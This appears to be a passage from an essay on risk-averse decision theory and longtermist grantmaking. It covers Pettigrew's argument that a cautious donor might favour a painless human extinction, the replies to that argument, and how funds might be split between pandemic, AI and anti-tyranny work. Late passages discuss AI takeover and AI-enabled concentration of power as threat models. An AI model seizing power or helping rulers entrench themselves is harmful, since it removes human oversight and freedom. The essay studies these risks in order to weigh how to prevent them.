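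Unrelated gambles can still reduce the effect of risk aversion on how the funder splits the budget. If the funder is risk-averse about the good its grants add, two other grants, each with an independent, even chance of adding 2 units or nothing, raise the best AI share from 47% to 60%, and thirteen are enough to raise it to 100%. If the funder is instead risk-averse about the state of the world, and Long is 1,000 units worse than Short, it takes about 260,000 such grants to move the budget from other catastrophic-risk work to AI work. The funder's own grants can't provide that much independent risk. Uncertainty about the rest of the universe might, as Tarsney argues, but the long-run argument alone doesn't show that a funder should ignore which timeline is worse.

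### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

If caution about the state of the world survives these objections, it can have disturbing implications. Longtermists think the most urgent priorities are those that give humanity a long and good future. They usually defend this by expected value, and Pettigrew asks what follows if we keep their account of what is good but use REU instead. His example has four possible futures. In the long happy future, 10 billion people at a time live at an extraordinary level of happiness for a billion years, and each year of one such life counts as one unit of value.

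| Future | Value | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or to an imaginary charity that raises it by the same amount through a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

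Under expected value, preventing extinction adds about a billion units. It makes both the happy and the miserable future slightly more likely, but the happy one is 100 times as likely to begin with. For a donor with r(p) = p^1.5, the weight of the long happy future drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, because it is the best outcome and very improbable. The weight of the miserable future rises by half, because it is the worst outcome. The happy future then contributes about 0.3 trillion units to the total score, the mediocre one 0.1 trillion, and the miserable one −1.5 trillion. Making all three more likely therefore lowers the score by about 9 million units, and making extinction more likely raises it by the same amount, so this donor should give to the charity that hastens extinction.

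Reversing the ranking takes only moderate caution. Someone with the same risk function would swap an even chance of seeing 100 new birds for a guaranteed 36. With Pettigrew's figures, the ranking reverses once the function's exponent passes about 1.41. Pettigrew also argues that even a donor who doesn't mind risk should choose as a cautious donor would, because most people are cautious and the donor should respect their attitudes. This second argument depends on combining the attitudes of possible populations, which Mogensen, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give good reason to doubt, but the argument about donors who are themselves cautious does not depend on it.

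Pettigrew isn't advising anyone to do this. The paper ends without a verdict, and Pettigrew hopes it will make readers think harder about risk in moral decisions without changing where they give or whether they accept effective altruism. Pettigrew challenges longtermists to say which of their assumptions they would give up, or to explain why morality requires neutrality about risk when rationality doesn't.

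### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew's result holds for any chance of extinction and for a wide range of assumptions about how much a donation can change that chance. It is less secure if the happy future contains goods with no equally bad counterpart, such as great art and science. With r(p) = p^1.5, preventing extinction is again the better option if such goods make the happy future between two and three times as good as the miserable one is bad.

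The most important assumption is that a very happy future is extremely unlikely. If its probability is instead one in 1,000, and the miserable future is still 100 times less likely, the same donor prefers to prevent extinction, because r(p) = p^1.5 no longer reduces the happy future's weight so severely. With r(p) = p², the donor prefers this only if the happy future's probability is at least about one in 100. Many longtermists would put it well above that.

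The effect of risk aversion also depends on how the possible outcomes are ranked. In an earlier draft, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) reports a lecture in which Buchak put preventing extinction ahead of present health, and present health ahead of raising the chance of a wonderful future. Her risk-averse donor ranks insurance, steady gains and lottery tickets in the same order. Risk aversion makes preventing extinction a priority if extinction is about the worst thing that could happen, but it can have the opposite effect if some realistic futures are far worse.

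### Making miserable futures less likely

Someone who fears a miserable future can try to prevent it directly, such as by working against permanent totalitarianism. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, for a given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to replace misery with a good or mediocre future than with extinction. This is true whatever one's attitude to risk. The next table applies this reply to Pettigrew's figures. Each project changes the probability of one outcome by a thousandth of its current value, and the project against misery shifts that probability to the mediocre future.

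| Project | Change in expected value | Change in REU, r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Make extinction less likely | +1 billion | −9 million |
| Make extinction more likely | −1 billion | +9 million |
| Make the miserable future less likely | +1 billion | +1.5 billion |

A donor who maximises expected value is indifferent between preventing extinction and preventing misery. The cautious donor considers preventing misery about 170 times as good as hastening extinction, and would choose to hasten extinction only if work against misery were extremely ineffective.

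One could answer that extinction would permanently end threats such as totalitarianism, which may otherwise keep returning. But the peaceful charity in Pettigrew's example has no realistic counterpart, because a voluntary end to humanity would need everyone to take part. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that other routes to extinction, such as war or reckless AI development, would make a long miserable future more likely. A cautious person therefore has strong reasons against all of them, apart from the killing.

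The replies don't support every argument for keeping humanity going. One common argument is that survival gives us time to learn more and gain new abilities. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that humanity has already decided to end itself, but can wait in case it becomes able to stop another planet from turning into a dystopia. With r(p) = p², acting at once scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though the only thing waiting could do is give humanity a useful option. Waiting adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best result than from the worst. So a funder who uses REU can't assume that a project is worthwhile just because it keeps options open.

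### What this means for dividing the money

Risk aversion about how the world turns out therefore matters mainly for choosing which catastrophe to prevent. If the worst futures would come from people misusing AI or using it to lock in their rule, a risk-averse funder has an extra reason to work on those dangers. The funder has no such extra reason to prevent extinction, whether from a pathogen, a nuclear war or AI itself.

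Longtermists have been moving in this direction for other reasons. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a shift in focus from AI takeover towards extreme concentration of power among humans. Likely causes include better prospects for making AI do what people intend, AI progress that is too fast for governments to keep up with but slow enough for ambitious people to exploit, and the state of American politics. In a reply to Hutchinson, the philosopher William MacAskill reported a small, self-selected survey of 16 people at the February summit, in which AI-enabled concentration of power came first among nine priorities, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth.

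MacAskill also argues that AI safety mostly isn't about extinction. He estimates that if AI takes power from humans, the chance that they survive past 2100 is more than 50% and perhaps 80% or more. If that is right, the value of preventing a takeover depends on how the survivors would live and what the AI would do with the future. A risk-averse funder would give extra weight to preventing a cruel takeover, but not to preventing one that left people free and comfortable.

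How much extra weight risk aversion gives to preventing miserable futures depends on how likely a good future is. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a miserable future −100, and their chances are 88%, 10% and 2%. A pandemic programme cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and the surviving futures are good or miserable in the same proportions as before. Work against AI-enabled tyranny turns miserable futures into good ones. To match the pandemic programme, this work has to cut the chance of a miserable future by 0.48 percentage points under expected value and 0.45 points under the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p², so caution should hardly affect an optimist's choice between the two.

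If the chances are instead 30% for a good future, 60% for extinction and 10% for misery, work against tyranny must cut the chance of misery by 0.25 percentage points to match the pandemic programme in expected value. For the funder with r(p) = p², the pandemic programme has almost no value, because the added chance of a good future barely makes up for the added chance of misery. That funder would do better to support almost any effective work against tyranny. Pandemic and nuclear projects could regain some of their value by preventing disasters that leave survivors poor, frightened and easier to rule by force.

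Someone who takes this view should also check that an AI project doesn't make tyranny easier. A method that makes AI systems reliably obey their owners could prevent an AI takeover but also help a dictator. In an earlier draft, Pettigrew raises a related worry that researchers who imagine the most devastating uses of a technology may give bad actors a blueprint.

Hutchinson has a different doubt, which is that extinction is clearly permanent, but other attempts to shape the distant future usually lose their influence over time. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. Advanced AI might remove that limit by letting rulers live indefinitely, but Hutchinson notes that rapid technological change has also upset balances of power in the past. A 50-year tyranny is terrible, but far less bad than the billion years of misery in Pettigrew's example, so a risk-averse altruist would give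 it much less extra weight.

Some projects avoid the choice. Hutchinson's examples are a pause in AI development, which would give society time to prepare for several dangers, and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, who could reveal a dangerous system or a planned seizure of power.
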